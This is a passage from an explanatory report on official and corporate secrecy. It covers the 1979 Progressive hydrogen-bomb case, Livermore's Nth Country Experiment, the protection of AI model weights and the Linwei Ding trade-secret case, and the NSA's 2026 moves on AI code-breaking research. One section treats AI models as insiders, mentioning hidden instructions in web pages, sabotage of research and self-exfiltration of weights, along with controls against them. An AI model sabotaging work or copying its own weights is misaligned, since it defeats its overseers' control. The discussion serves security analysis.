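Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, to last until a full trial. He knew of no earlier case of an American court stopping a publication in this way. In his opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), he accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb also requires a large industry and resourceful scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized nation develop one faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". To show how long capable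 people can miss a simple idea, he cited a French team's oversight about chain reactions in the late 1930s, which no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

The obvious precedent was the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought that case was different because the study was historical, the government had given no strong reason why publishing it would endanger security, and no specific statute had covered it. He compared Morland's technical details to troop movements in wartime, and the Court had long accepted that a government could stop those from being published. He also did not see why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

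He gave most weight to what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly silenced the magazine, someone could later correct the mistake, but if he wrongly allowed publication, the result might be nuclear war. In rough terms, suppose that publication raises the chance of a catastrophe by *p*, that the catastrophe would do harm *H*, and that censorship does harm *C*. Warren's reasoning favours censorship whenever

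*pH* > *C*.

When the harm *H* is nuclear war, even a tiny probability *p* is enough to justify blocking publication. Justice William Brennan proposed a far stricter test in the Pentagon Papers case. It would have required proof that publication "must inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause such an event, which amounts to a *p* close to 1. Warren found that the harm would be direct and immediate, but he also found that a country would still need years to build a bomb after reading the article, which makes his conclusion doubtful.

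Warren's argument also depends on what this article would add. If a foreign government can work out the answer itself, or another newspaper prints it, *p* falls towards zero however terrible *H* is.

### How the secret got out

Joe Manning, a reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, spent a week in public libraries and published his own article on thermonuclear weapons. The *Progressive*'s editor, Erwin Knoll, said in a talk broadcast by MPR (1979) that the magazine had submitted Manning's article as evidence, but that the court order forbade him even to say whether it was accurate. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report on the 1956 hydrogen bomb tests on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library and mailed copies to newspapers. The government replied that readers would need Morland's article to understand the report, and the injunction stayed in force.

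The lawsuit revealed information. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the Department's security rules barred its experts from publicly confirming or denying the accuracy of articles on weapons design. But Secretary of Defense Harold Brown swore in a public affidavit that Morland's article correctly described the general principles. Scientists at two government laboratories considered this a serious security breach, though the Department maintained that a similar affidavit by another expert was unclassified.

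Morland also learned from the case. He and the editors had chosen not to seek clearances, so their lawyers could not show them the secret filings. But he gathered that the article the government was trying to suppress contained errors, and he began a list of corrections. An anonymous correspondent sent him a 1976 newspaper clipping and vouched for its diagram. Edited court papers later supplied some of the remaining corrections.

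On 27 August Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent a letter containing much the same restricted information to members of Congress and several newspapers. The government got a court order against a student newspaper in Berkeley on 15 September, but another newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, published the letter the next day. On 17 September the Justice Department dropped its case on the grounds that publication had made it pointless. *The Progressive* printed Morland's original article in November and his corrections a month later.

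The Supreme Court had refused in July to speed up the magazine's appeal, because the magazine had itself caused delays. An appeals court had heard arguments on 13 September but never ruled. In September 1980 the two sides settled the remaining dispute over secret court papers, and Warren announced that the government would not prosecute anyone. The magazine had to pay its own legal costs, about $250,000.

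The Department of Energy told Congress that the Act had been "an effective legal mechanism". Congressman Paul McCloskey disagreed: "It didn't work. It didn't suppress the information." The Act had produced three court orders and delayed the article by about half a year, but it could not bind people the government did not know about.

### What the case left open about born secret

Warren never expressly ruled on whether information that a private person works out is secret from birth. He held that the Act was neither vague nor too broad as applied to this case, and that disclosing information includes publishing it in a magazine. The House committee thought this could be read as tacit acceptance of the born-secret rule. But Warren also found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public, and wrote that the danger would have justified an injunction even without the Act. His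 decision could therefore stand even if the born-secret rule did not cover private work.

The case did not settle whether Congress meant the Act to cover a private person's own deductions, or whether the First Amendment would allow it to. No higher court considered whether public facts can become secret when someone combines them. The case also left open whether a writer could go to prison for publishing such work, which is a separate question from whether a judge may stop publication beforehand. Warren had decided only, on a preliminary basis, that the government was likely to win, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

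### Three physicists and a library

Morland had help from people who knew more than he did, so his success is an imperfect test of what an outsider can deduce. Fifteen years earlier, the Livermore weapons laboratory had run a better-controlled test on the simpler problem of designing a fission bomb. It was called the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever nation might next acquire nuclear weapons. The laboratory asked physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a "credible" bomb from unclassified literature. The bomb had to be powerful enough that a few would increase a small country's influence in foreign affairs.

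*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) states that David Dobson and David Pipkorn began working half-time in May 1964, and Robert Selden joined full-time in March 1965. Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory had planned for the experiment to take one year, but the team submitted its final report in December 1966, after about two and a half years and three person-years of work. In April 1967 the laboratory ran a hypothetical test, calculating what the bomb would have done.

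*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes a rule that the physicists and the supervising committee could communicate only in writing, so that facial expressions would not give hints. Staff supplied the results of calculations and experiments the physicists requested, but were not supposed to volunteer anything more. The three physicists recorded every building they had visited and every suspicious remark they had overheard. They also needed Q clearances, because under the born-secret rule anything they worked out about bomb design would be Restricted Data as soon as they thought of it.

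The experiment succeeded. A weapons designer told them after their last briefing at Livermore that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records. Its power would have been of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's. They had chosen implosion, the harder method, partly because they found it more interesting than the uranium gun, which they thought they could have finished much sooner.

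Livermore's reviewers could reasonably conclude that a few able physicists could design a workable fission bomb without stolen secrets, but not that any three physicists could. The laboratory hired selectively, and the National Security Archive cites the laboratory's judgement that these three were in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. In Frank's summary report, two reviewers who had checked the design with computer programs that the team could not use disagreed with some of the team's numbers and called its confidence in the expected yield "unwarranted". One team's success also doesn't show how often such teams would fail, and nobody ran a second team with access to secret documents to measure how much time the documents would have saved.

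The experiment also left out most of the work of building a weapon. The physicists did not have to produce plutonium, and they were told to assume that workshops could make any material into any shape. They had the laboratory's computers, and experienced staff gave reliable answers to their written questions. A real newcomer would have had to run the tests itself and find its own mistakes. However, asking questions in writing was slow, and the team could not discuss its ideas with other specialists as a national programme could.

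The result does not directly extend to the hydrogen bomb, which was Morland's subject. The team thought its fission bomb was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. It acknowledged that further study might change its mind.

### Scarce material or scarce knowledge

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Aliprandini and Goodwin (2024) put the current number at nine or more. If three people new to the field could design a bomb in the 1960s, a lack of design knowledge probably does not explain why so few countries have built one.

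The more persuasive explanation is that fissile material is hard to get. Livermore's cost estimates support this. The design took three person-years, while the plutonium plants would have needed several hundred employees, about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run. The Manhattan Project also spent far more on Oak Ridge and Hanford than on Los Alamos. A stolen design leads to a first bomb sooner only if the plutonium would otherwise have been ready before the design.

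Material is also easier to control than knowledge. Guards can count plutonium and sometimes recover it, and one country cannot use a kilogram that another has already used. But every government could read Hansen's letter once the *Madison Press Connection* had printed it. Political choices, alliances and treaties have also kept countries from building weapons, so material controls are only part of the reason there are so few nuclear powers.

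Secrecy still has a good defence, partly because withholding production methods is one way to keep fissile material scarce. Fermi's withheld measurement of graphite could have helped Germany build a reactor, and centrifuge research was sensitive because it too could help a country make the material.

Design secrets may also matter more for hydrogen bombs. A country with fission bombs already has a source of fissile material, so the design can become its main obstacle. Warren noted that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the United States first exploded one, and took this as a sign that the information was not easy to find. This is weak evidence, because the other countries may have lacked the industry, the opportunity to test, or the wish to build one.

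A newcomer who finds the right answer may not know that it is right. Dobson and Selden did not know whether their bomb would work until a weapons designer told them, and Morland corrected his diagram with the help of people and papers from inside the system. A country without such help must spend time and money checking its design, and perhaps carry out a test explosion that uses up scarce material. The government's worst mistake in the *Progressive* case may have been publicly confirming that Morland was broadly correct, which he could not have learned from an encyclopedia.

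Some of the knowledge needed to make nuclear weapons is never written down. The National Security Archive cites work by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi on the tacit skills that weapons designers acquire through practice and by working with experienced colleagues. This makes a published article less dangerous than it may look. It also suggests that keeping experienced people from working for another country matters more than suppressing a diagram.

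Secrecy probably did less than the scarcity of fissile material to keep nuclear weapons rare, but it could still delay a newcomer by months or years. That delay shrinks as open science advances. Dobson and his colleagues could read twenty years of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors that nobody at wartime Los Alamos had.

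## AI companies in 2026: who holds the secrets and how they are kept

Everything a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable AI models) has to guard is easier to steal than plutonium. Its most valuable possession is a computer file containing a model's weights, the huge collection of numbers whose values are set by training. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough suitable chips can run the model. Copying leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice the theft.

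### Weights, methods and findings

An insider can copy the weights onto a drive, and a hacker can take them over the network. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose ways to stop both. Their draft comes from a non-profit task force that works with engineers from the AI companies, and SL5, or Security Level 5, means protection good enough to stand a chance against the world's best intelligence services. A company would keep its weights on isolated machines in a single building, on a network with no outside connection. It would also put a physical limit on how much data could leave those machines. Moving a file of *S* bytes over a link that carries *b* bits a second takes

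8*S*/*b*

seconds. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each could leave in about 13 minutes at ten billion bits a second, but would need three months at one million. These sizes and speeds are only illustrative. The limit would apply to the company's own staff too, who would have to carry anything larger between sites on encrypted drives, and the draft accepts that this may make it impractical to train one model in several places.

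Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make models cheaper to train or more capable, are much smaller. An engineer can remember one and explain it in a job interview, so a slow cable does not protect them. Outsiders can also rediscover them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. An ordinary consumer doesn't own that much computing power, but a university could easily obtain it.

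Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, and only a company with many chips can find out which. The most valuable secret may therefore be a list of the ideas that worked at large scale. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had a similar problem, because they could design a bomb but needed a weapons designer to confirm that it would explode.

Companies also discover what their models can do, for instance that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Knowing this alone may encourage a malicious user to try. A company has good reasons to share such a finding with officials and outside testers, so more people learn of it, and a customer experimenting with the same model may discover it independently.

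### Counting the people

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had roughly 5,000 employees in June 2026, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*. This unofficial figure includes lawyers and salespeople who have no reason to see a training method. Five companies of that size would employ about 25,000 people.

Scher counts researchers instead of employees. He puts the number relevant to frontier AI development in the thousands or tens of thousands, and considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate.

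| Group | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Los Alamos staff at the end of the war | just over 2,500 |
| Anthropic, all staff, June 2026 | about 5,000 |
| Technical staff at all frontier AI companies (Scher) | thousands |
| Researchers relevant to frontier AI (Scher) | tens of thousands |
| Manhattan Project at its peak | 125,310 |
| Manhattan Project, total hires | about 610,000 |
| All software engineers and AI chip company staff (Scher) | tens of millions |

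By these figures, the frontier AI workforce is larger than wartime Los Alamos's and smaller than the Manhattan Project's. Los Alamos is the closer comparison because everyone at an AI company knows that it makes AI models, and many of its engineers have to understand how. Most of the 125,000 people on the Manhattan Project could not have explained what they were making.

Scher's estimate also includes capable people who have never worked for a frontier company, because he wants to know whom inspectors would have to watch if governments banned some AI research. The number who know any one company's best methods must be much smaller, though no company publishes it. That number matters because, at the illustrative leak rate used earlier (0.1% per person per year), a secret known to all 5,000 employees has less than a 1% chance of lasting the year, while one known to 100 people has a 90% chance.

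### Contracts, badges and former intelligence officers

The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, describes Google's controls in detail. Every employee signs a contract to hold confidential information "in strict confidence", to keep no copies after leaving, and not to take on competing work while employed. Guards, cameras and badge readers control access to the buildings. Software logs file transfers and alerts the security team if someone's badge opens a door in one place while their account logs in from another. Google also limits network access for staff travelling in China, North Korea or Iran. It applies its own need-to-know rule, without the government, by restricting its most sensitive files to people whose jobs concern them.

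Prosecutors had a legal reason to describe all this. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and the information is valuable because others don't know it. This protection is much narrower than the Atomic Energy Act's. A rival who works out the same method independently has not broken trade secret law, and the owner can publish the secret at any time. A dangerous finding with no commercial value might not count as a trade secret.

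AI companies have recently begun to hire from intelligence agencies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* investigation published in November 2026. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI has also put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its most advanced AI laboratory. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence services for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. It told investors that it expects more approaches from "individuals seeking employment under false identities", and that foreign states or competitors might pressure employees after they join.

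Groves also put counterintelligence officers among his workers. Those officers could open private letters, and the Army could draft a suspect and post him to northern Canada. An AI company can monitor its own computers and dismiss people. Hiring a former CIA officer gives the company experience and contacts, but no legal power over what an engineer does at home.

### The case of Linwei Ding

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019. He wrote software that helped the company's data centres run AI efficiently, and the job gave him access to confidential information about their chips and systems. In May 2022 he began copying this information by pasting the contents of Google's files into a note-taking application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. This method helped him avoid immediate detection, and over the next year he uploaded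 more than 1,000 files.

Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company in China, and that November he told its members they only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. He did not tell Google about either company.

Google first caught Ding in December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors there as a chief executive. Its staff searched his network history only after that, and found the first thousand files. Camera footage showed that a colleague had been scanning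 Ding's badge to make him appear to be at the office. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

Google had most of the evidence in its logs for a year and a half, but nobody put it together. Unlike the investigators of Fuchs, Google had a record to check and could establish within days what Ding had taken.

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024 and expanded the case to fourteen counts in February 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*.

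| | Economic espionage | Theft of trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose to be proved | To benefit a foreign government, or knowing that it would | To benefit anyone other than the owner, knowing that it would injure the owner |
| Maximum for each count | 15 years and $5 million | 10 years and $250,000 |
| Counts against Ding | 7 | 7 |
| Jury, January 2026 | Guilty | Guilty |
| Judge, August 2026 | Acquitted | Conviction upheld |

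The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called the jury's verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Prosecutors had shown that the engineer, Ding, cited Chinese government policy to investors and applied to a state programme that recruits experts from abroad. But according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the judge, Vince Chhabria, found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

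On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and two years of supervision, and ordered him to repay nearly $190,000. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

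Jonathan Toebbe was sentenced to more than 19 years for trying to sell restricted papers on submarine reactors. He approached a foreign government, while Ding wanted to get rich, but the laws also differ. The Atomic Energy Act punishes someone who means to give a foreign *nation* an advantage, which could arguably include its industry, while the economic espionage law requires a link to a foreign *government* or its agents. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* makes the related point that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese state. A thief who plans to start a company abroad may therefore face only the lighter charge of theft, even if that country's government ends up with the technology.

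### Vetting by government or by the company

A background check in 2019 would probably not have stopped Ding, because he started stealing three years after Google hired him. His case also shows the weakness of rules that rely on employees to report their own outside interests. The agenda *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) uses his case to argue for vetting closer to the government's, repeated throughout employment.

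The agenda draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Gekker and colleagues point out that ordinary commercial checks cover little beyond criminal records and past jobs, and cannot identify people whose debts or foreign intelligence contacts make them vulnerable. North Korean operatives have obtained American technology jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures. Government investigators can look into these risks, and in some cases lying to them is a crime.

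The agenda describes two ways to use those powers. The government could give security clearances to AI researchers in sensitive jobs, or carry out selected checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. The agenda also proposes helping AI companies obtain facility clearances, which allow a company to handle classified information. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company, normally because it wants the company to do classified work. Gekker and colleagues want federal agencies to make formal sponsorship part of a lasting partnership with the AI companies. The companies would gain access to secret intelligence about who is trying to steal from them, and could bid for classified contracts. The government would be offering these benefits in return for control, as it did with the AEC's access permits.

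The Department of Energy's investigations in the early 1990s could support a larger cleared workforce, so the number of researchers is not the main obstacle. The agenda's larger concern is that very strict vetting could slow research, put off talented applicants and leave a company dependent on the few people with access. Companies would also need trained security officers, and the government would have to decide which companies the rules covered and how to protect the commercial secrets they handed over.

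The SL5 draft would rely on the state as little as possible. Every job would be assigned one of five sensitivity levels, and everyone would fill in a private version of the government's clearance questionnaire. From the third level up, employees would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth, the company would interview employees and their referees. The fifth level covers people with custody of the weights, who would have to work in pairs in the most secure areas and accept some restrictions after leaving the company. The company would recheck them every 13 months, whereas the Department of Energy has traditionally renewed clearances every five years.

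Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is "inherently limited" and may not be enough without government help. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk from foreign agents, so government help may not be enough either. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but Gekker and colleagues estimate that it would take at least five years with active support from the national security agencies.

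### Rival employers and paying customers

An AI researcher who leaves one company can often join a competitor that wants what he knows, whereas a weapons scientist who lost his clearance in 1954 had nowhere else to practise his speciality. Because AI companies compete, they hide their methods from each other, which divides the industry's knowledge into compartments, but researchers take some of that knowledge with them every time they change jobs.

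California, where several of the leading companies are based, makes such moves easy. Since 1872, its law has voided nearly all agreements not to compete with a former employer. A company there can stop an employee from working for a rival on the side, as Google's contract does, but not from joining one the day after resigning. It can forbid former employees to use its secrets in a new job, though it may never find out whether they do. The SL5 draft's restrictions on former custodians of model weights would have to comply with this law.

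Companies sometimes catch people who take documents. Anthony Levandowski, who worked on self-driving cars at Google and then at Uber, was sentenced to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. He admitted one of 33 counts of trade-secret theft, and President Trump later pardoned him. But his case and Ding's both depended on files they had taken. A researcher who takes only what he remembers is far harder to prosecute, because a court has to separate his former employer's secrets from his own skill, which the AEC could not do with Keith Brueckner.

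Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign nationals. If only citizens could hold a clearance, these researchers would be barred from the most sensitive work, even those who developed the methods involved. Companies cannot easily adopt a citizens-only rule on their own, because federal law generally forbids employers to reject refugees and many permanent residents for not being citizens, unless a law or government contract requires citizenship. A company with such a contract can lawfully exclude people it would otherwise have to consider.

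AI research also developed openly. Researchers built their careers on published papers, and some companies still release their model weights for anyone to download. By contrast, almost everything the AEC inherited in 1947 was secret until an official released it. An AI company has to decide what to stop publishing in a field whose foundations are already public.

AI companies differ most from weapons plants in that they sell access to what they make. A customer can send a model millions of questions and train another model to imitate the answers, which is called distillation. Distillation does not recover the weights, but it can transfer some of the model's abilities without anyone entering the building. The SL5 draft therefore lists a model's outputs among the things a company must protect. A company could prevent distillation by not selling access to its models, and some may do this with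 models they use only for their own research, but most need the income to pay for the next model.

### Fewer researchers and a new kind of insider

AI is changing how many people need to know a company's secrets. It now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. People are still important to the work, but Scher expects the balance to shift substantially toward AI within the next several years. Thiergart and colleagues treat a laboratory close to fully automated research as the main case for their standard.

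A company that needs fewer researchers can confine its secrets to fewer people and select them more carefully, but each of them may know more. Suppose a company replaces ten engineers, who each understand a tenth of a method, with one person who directs AI agents and understands all of it. Only one person could then leak any of the method, instead of ten, but that person could leak all of it, which none of the ten could have done alone. Groves relied on having many workers who each knew very little, and automation removes that kind of job first.

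The agents also need access to secrets. To improve a company's training code, a model has to read that code and perhaps the records of past experiments. Governments are also giving models access to sensitive information. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) describes models that already work with classified documents and on restricted networks, and agents that the American military has authorised to use its most sensitive unclassified data.

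In some ways a model is easier to control than an employee. A company can record everything the model does at work, and Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. A model also cannot meet a courier in person, as Klaus Fuchs did in Santa Fe. But an outsider can hide instructions in a web page or data file that the model will read, and Thiergart and colleagues consider the best available defences inadequate against a sophisticated attacker. A model might also act against the company on its own, by sabotaging research or trying to copy its weights to an outside computer. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues treats this as a distinct insider threat, but so far contains no measures specific to it.

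Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, argue that some methods for managing human insiders would also work on AI systems, and regret that specialists in the two subjects have so little contact. Need-to-know carries over easily, since a company can give an agent only the files its task requires. Requiring a second approval for dangerous actions also carries over easily, provided the second approver is not another copy of the same model. The threat of prison or a ruined career has no obvious equivalent. The assumption that people leak independently does not obviously carry over either, because a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on thousands.

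Automation also makes the weights more worth stealing. Fuchs could give the Soviet Union what he knew, but not the staff of Los Alamos. A thief who copies a model that can do AI research also gets the ability to do much of the research staff's work, although he still needs chips to run the model. It is uncertain how much a shortage of chips would hold him back because, as Scher points out, nobody has publicly established how much computing power limits frontier research.

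## The NSA's proposed clearances for AI code-breaking research

By late 2026, AI models at a few American companies were making discoveries about encryption that the government wanted to keep secret. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of the internet's encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but no publicly known method can recover the primes from the product quickly enough to be useful. A faster method would be a piece of mathematics, perhaps only a few pages long.

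The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own. In December 2026, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering security clearances for people at AI companies who do code-breaking research, although the companies pay for the work and own the results.

### From summer to December

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the affair began in the summer with private talks between the Trump administration and AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. It is unclear, according to VandeHei, whether they all did.

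Two unnamed people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused cryptography research at the NSA's request. According to their account, reproduced in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Google's research almost stopped in November. One of the two said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI had recently paused its research, and three days later the *New York Times* attributed the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic to the NSA. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The same people may have talked to several news outlets, so these reports do not necessarily confirm each other.

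The public statements are more guarded. On 2 December the NSA and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and that there was no immediate, widespread threat. They urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) complains that the government would not say which systems were weak and that the experts who could have explained were keeping quiet.

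Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries. The statement does not mention a pause, and it describes testing models' code-breaking ability in the present tense, as something the companies do before releasing a model. But the companies also promise stronger safeguards to stop commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Strict enough safeguards on internal models would have much the same effect as a pause, so the statement neither confirms nor contradicts the press reports.

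The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies did such work and "who sees what when". On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The agency said its role was to protect the companies from foreign spies who were "actively targeting" their technology and people. In the passages Reuters quoted, it did not say whether it had asked anyone to stop.

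### Clearances, limits on customers and a first look

Reuters described three proposals, which the NSA had already shared with the companies. People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. Companies would limit how far commercial customers could use AI to find weaknesses in encryption. The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI code-breaking.

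Reuters could not determine whether the government meant these as formal requirements, how it would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) calls the NSA's action a directive rather than a request, and says the directive would cut off academics' access to AI tools for encryption research. It also describes the agency's legal authority as unclear.

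The legal powers described in earlier sections are poorly suited to this case. The Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" rule covers nuclear information and has no equivalent for cryptography. Ordinary classification applies only where the government has an interest in the information. The House Committee on Government Operations quotes President Carter's 1978 order, which barred officials from classifying private research that did not draw on classified information unless the government acquired "a proprietary interest". Patent law gives the government more power, because an agency head's opinion that disclosure would harm national security is enough for a secrecy order. By 1980 the armed services' patent board had requested more than 41,000 such orders in 40 years, and no court had reviewed whether one was appropriate. But a company can avoid such an order by not applying for a patent.

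The government could solve the problem by paying for the research, because the NSA could then write clearances into the contract, as the AEC did. Otherwise the NSA depends largely on the companies' cooperation, which they have reason to give. VandeHei reports that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models, so a company that refused the NSA might worry about getting its next model approved. The centrifuge firms of the 1960s stopped work under similar pressure.

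Clearing a small team would not overload the investigators, but it might still be slow. New top-secret-level clearances at the Department of Energy have recently taken about five months. One of Reuters's sources cited estimates that Chinese AI models were only 90 days behind American ones, and said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause. A researcher could therefore wait longer for a clearance than the American lead is estimated to last, although the 90 days refer to models in general and a Chinese company might be further behind in code-breaking.

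The other source said the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it. The companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign experts or reserve the research for Americans. On the Manhattan Project, Groves could accept the British mission's scientists on their government's word. An AI company's foreign employees often come from countries with no such agreement with the United States, and they can take jobs elsewhere.

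The limits on customers would also be difficult to apply, because a bank looking for flaws in its own encryption may ask a model the same questions as a thief. A company could give verified customers more access, but someone would have to decide who qualified, and an independent academic might find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose than a large bank would.

### The NSA and the academics

The NSA has tried to control civilian cryptography before. Governments did most of the serious work in the field until the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could listen to. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to a professional society of engineers as a private member. He said that presenting such papers at international meetings might break the arms-export rules, which treated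 encryption as a weapon. Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend Hellman more easily than his students, so he presented the students' papers himself at a conference that October.

In 1978 the Patent Office put a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew the order after protests. That year, Justice Department lawyers advised that using the export rules to block scientific papers on cryptography would violate the First Amendment.

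The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, still thought that some publications would damage national security, and the agency wanted a legal power to review them. In February 1981, a study group of academics and officials convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary system instead. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask them to change or withhold material. An advisory committee could consider disputes, but an author who disagreed was free to publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would damage research.

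Some cryptographers submitted their papers and others ignored the scheme. The share who took part is hard to estimate, because those who didn't had no reason to tell the NSA what they were writing. A high number of submissions would also be weak evidence that the scheme worked, since the cryptographers most likely to receive an objection had the most reason not to submit.

The weakness of such requests became obvious in 1989. Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students, had designed new encryption methods at Xerox, which agreed not to publish his paper after the NSA objected. But copies had already gone to outside reviewers, and one reached John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it on the internet. The government had lost control of the hydrogen bomb letter in much the same way ten years earlier.

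By then the larger dispute was over software. The government generally allowed companies to export encryption with keys of up to 40 bits, which have 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found one such key in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 computers. The rules made American products weak but didn't stop programmers abroad from writing strong encryption, so American software companies wanted the rules changed as much as civil liberties groups did.

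Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish it, and in 1995 he sued. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that computer source code is speech. She later ruled that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a government order that stops publication before it happens. The government moved most encryption from the arms-export rules to the Commerce Department's rules, and she ruled against those too. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed with her by two votes to one.

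*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than that result suggests. The appeals court withdrew its decision to let a larger group of judges rehear the case, but the government greatly relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the constitutional question, much as the *Progressive* case had. Commercial demand probably did at least as much as the courts to end the controls, because shops and banks needed strong encryption to do business online.

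The NSA has fewer people to persuade in 2026. In the 1980s its reviewers had to reach scattered academics who needed only paper and a modest computer, but the research that worries it now depends on models held by a handful of companies. A request to three companies can stop much of the work in the United States, just as Gregory Breit stopped American papers on fission by persuading a few journal editors. The First Amendment argument against restrictions may also be weaker. Bernstein wanted to publish something he had written, but a court might not treat running a model on a particular problem as speech.

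### Theft, rediscovery and time

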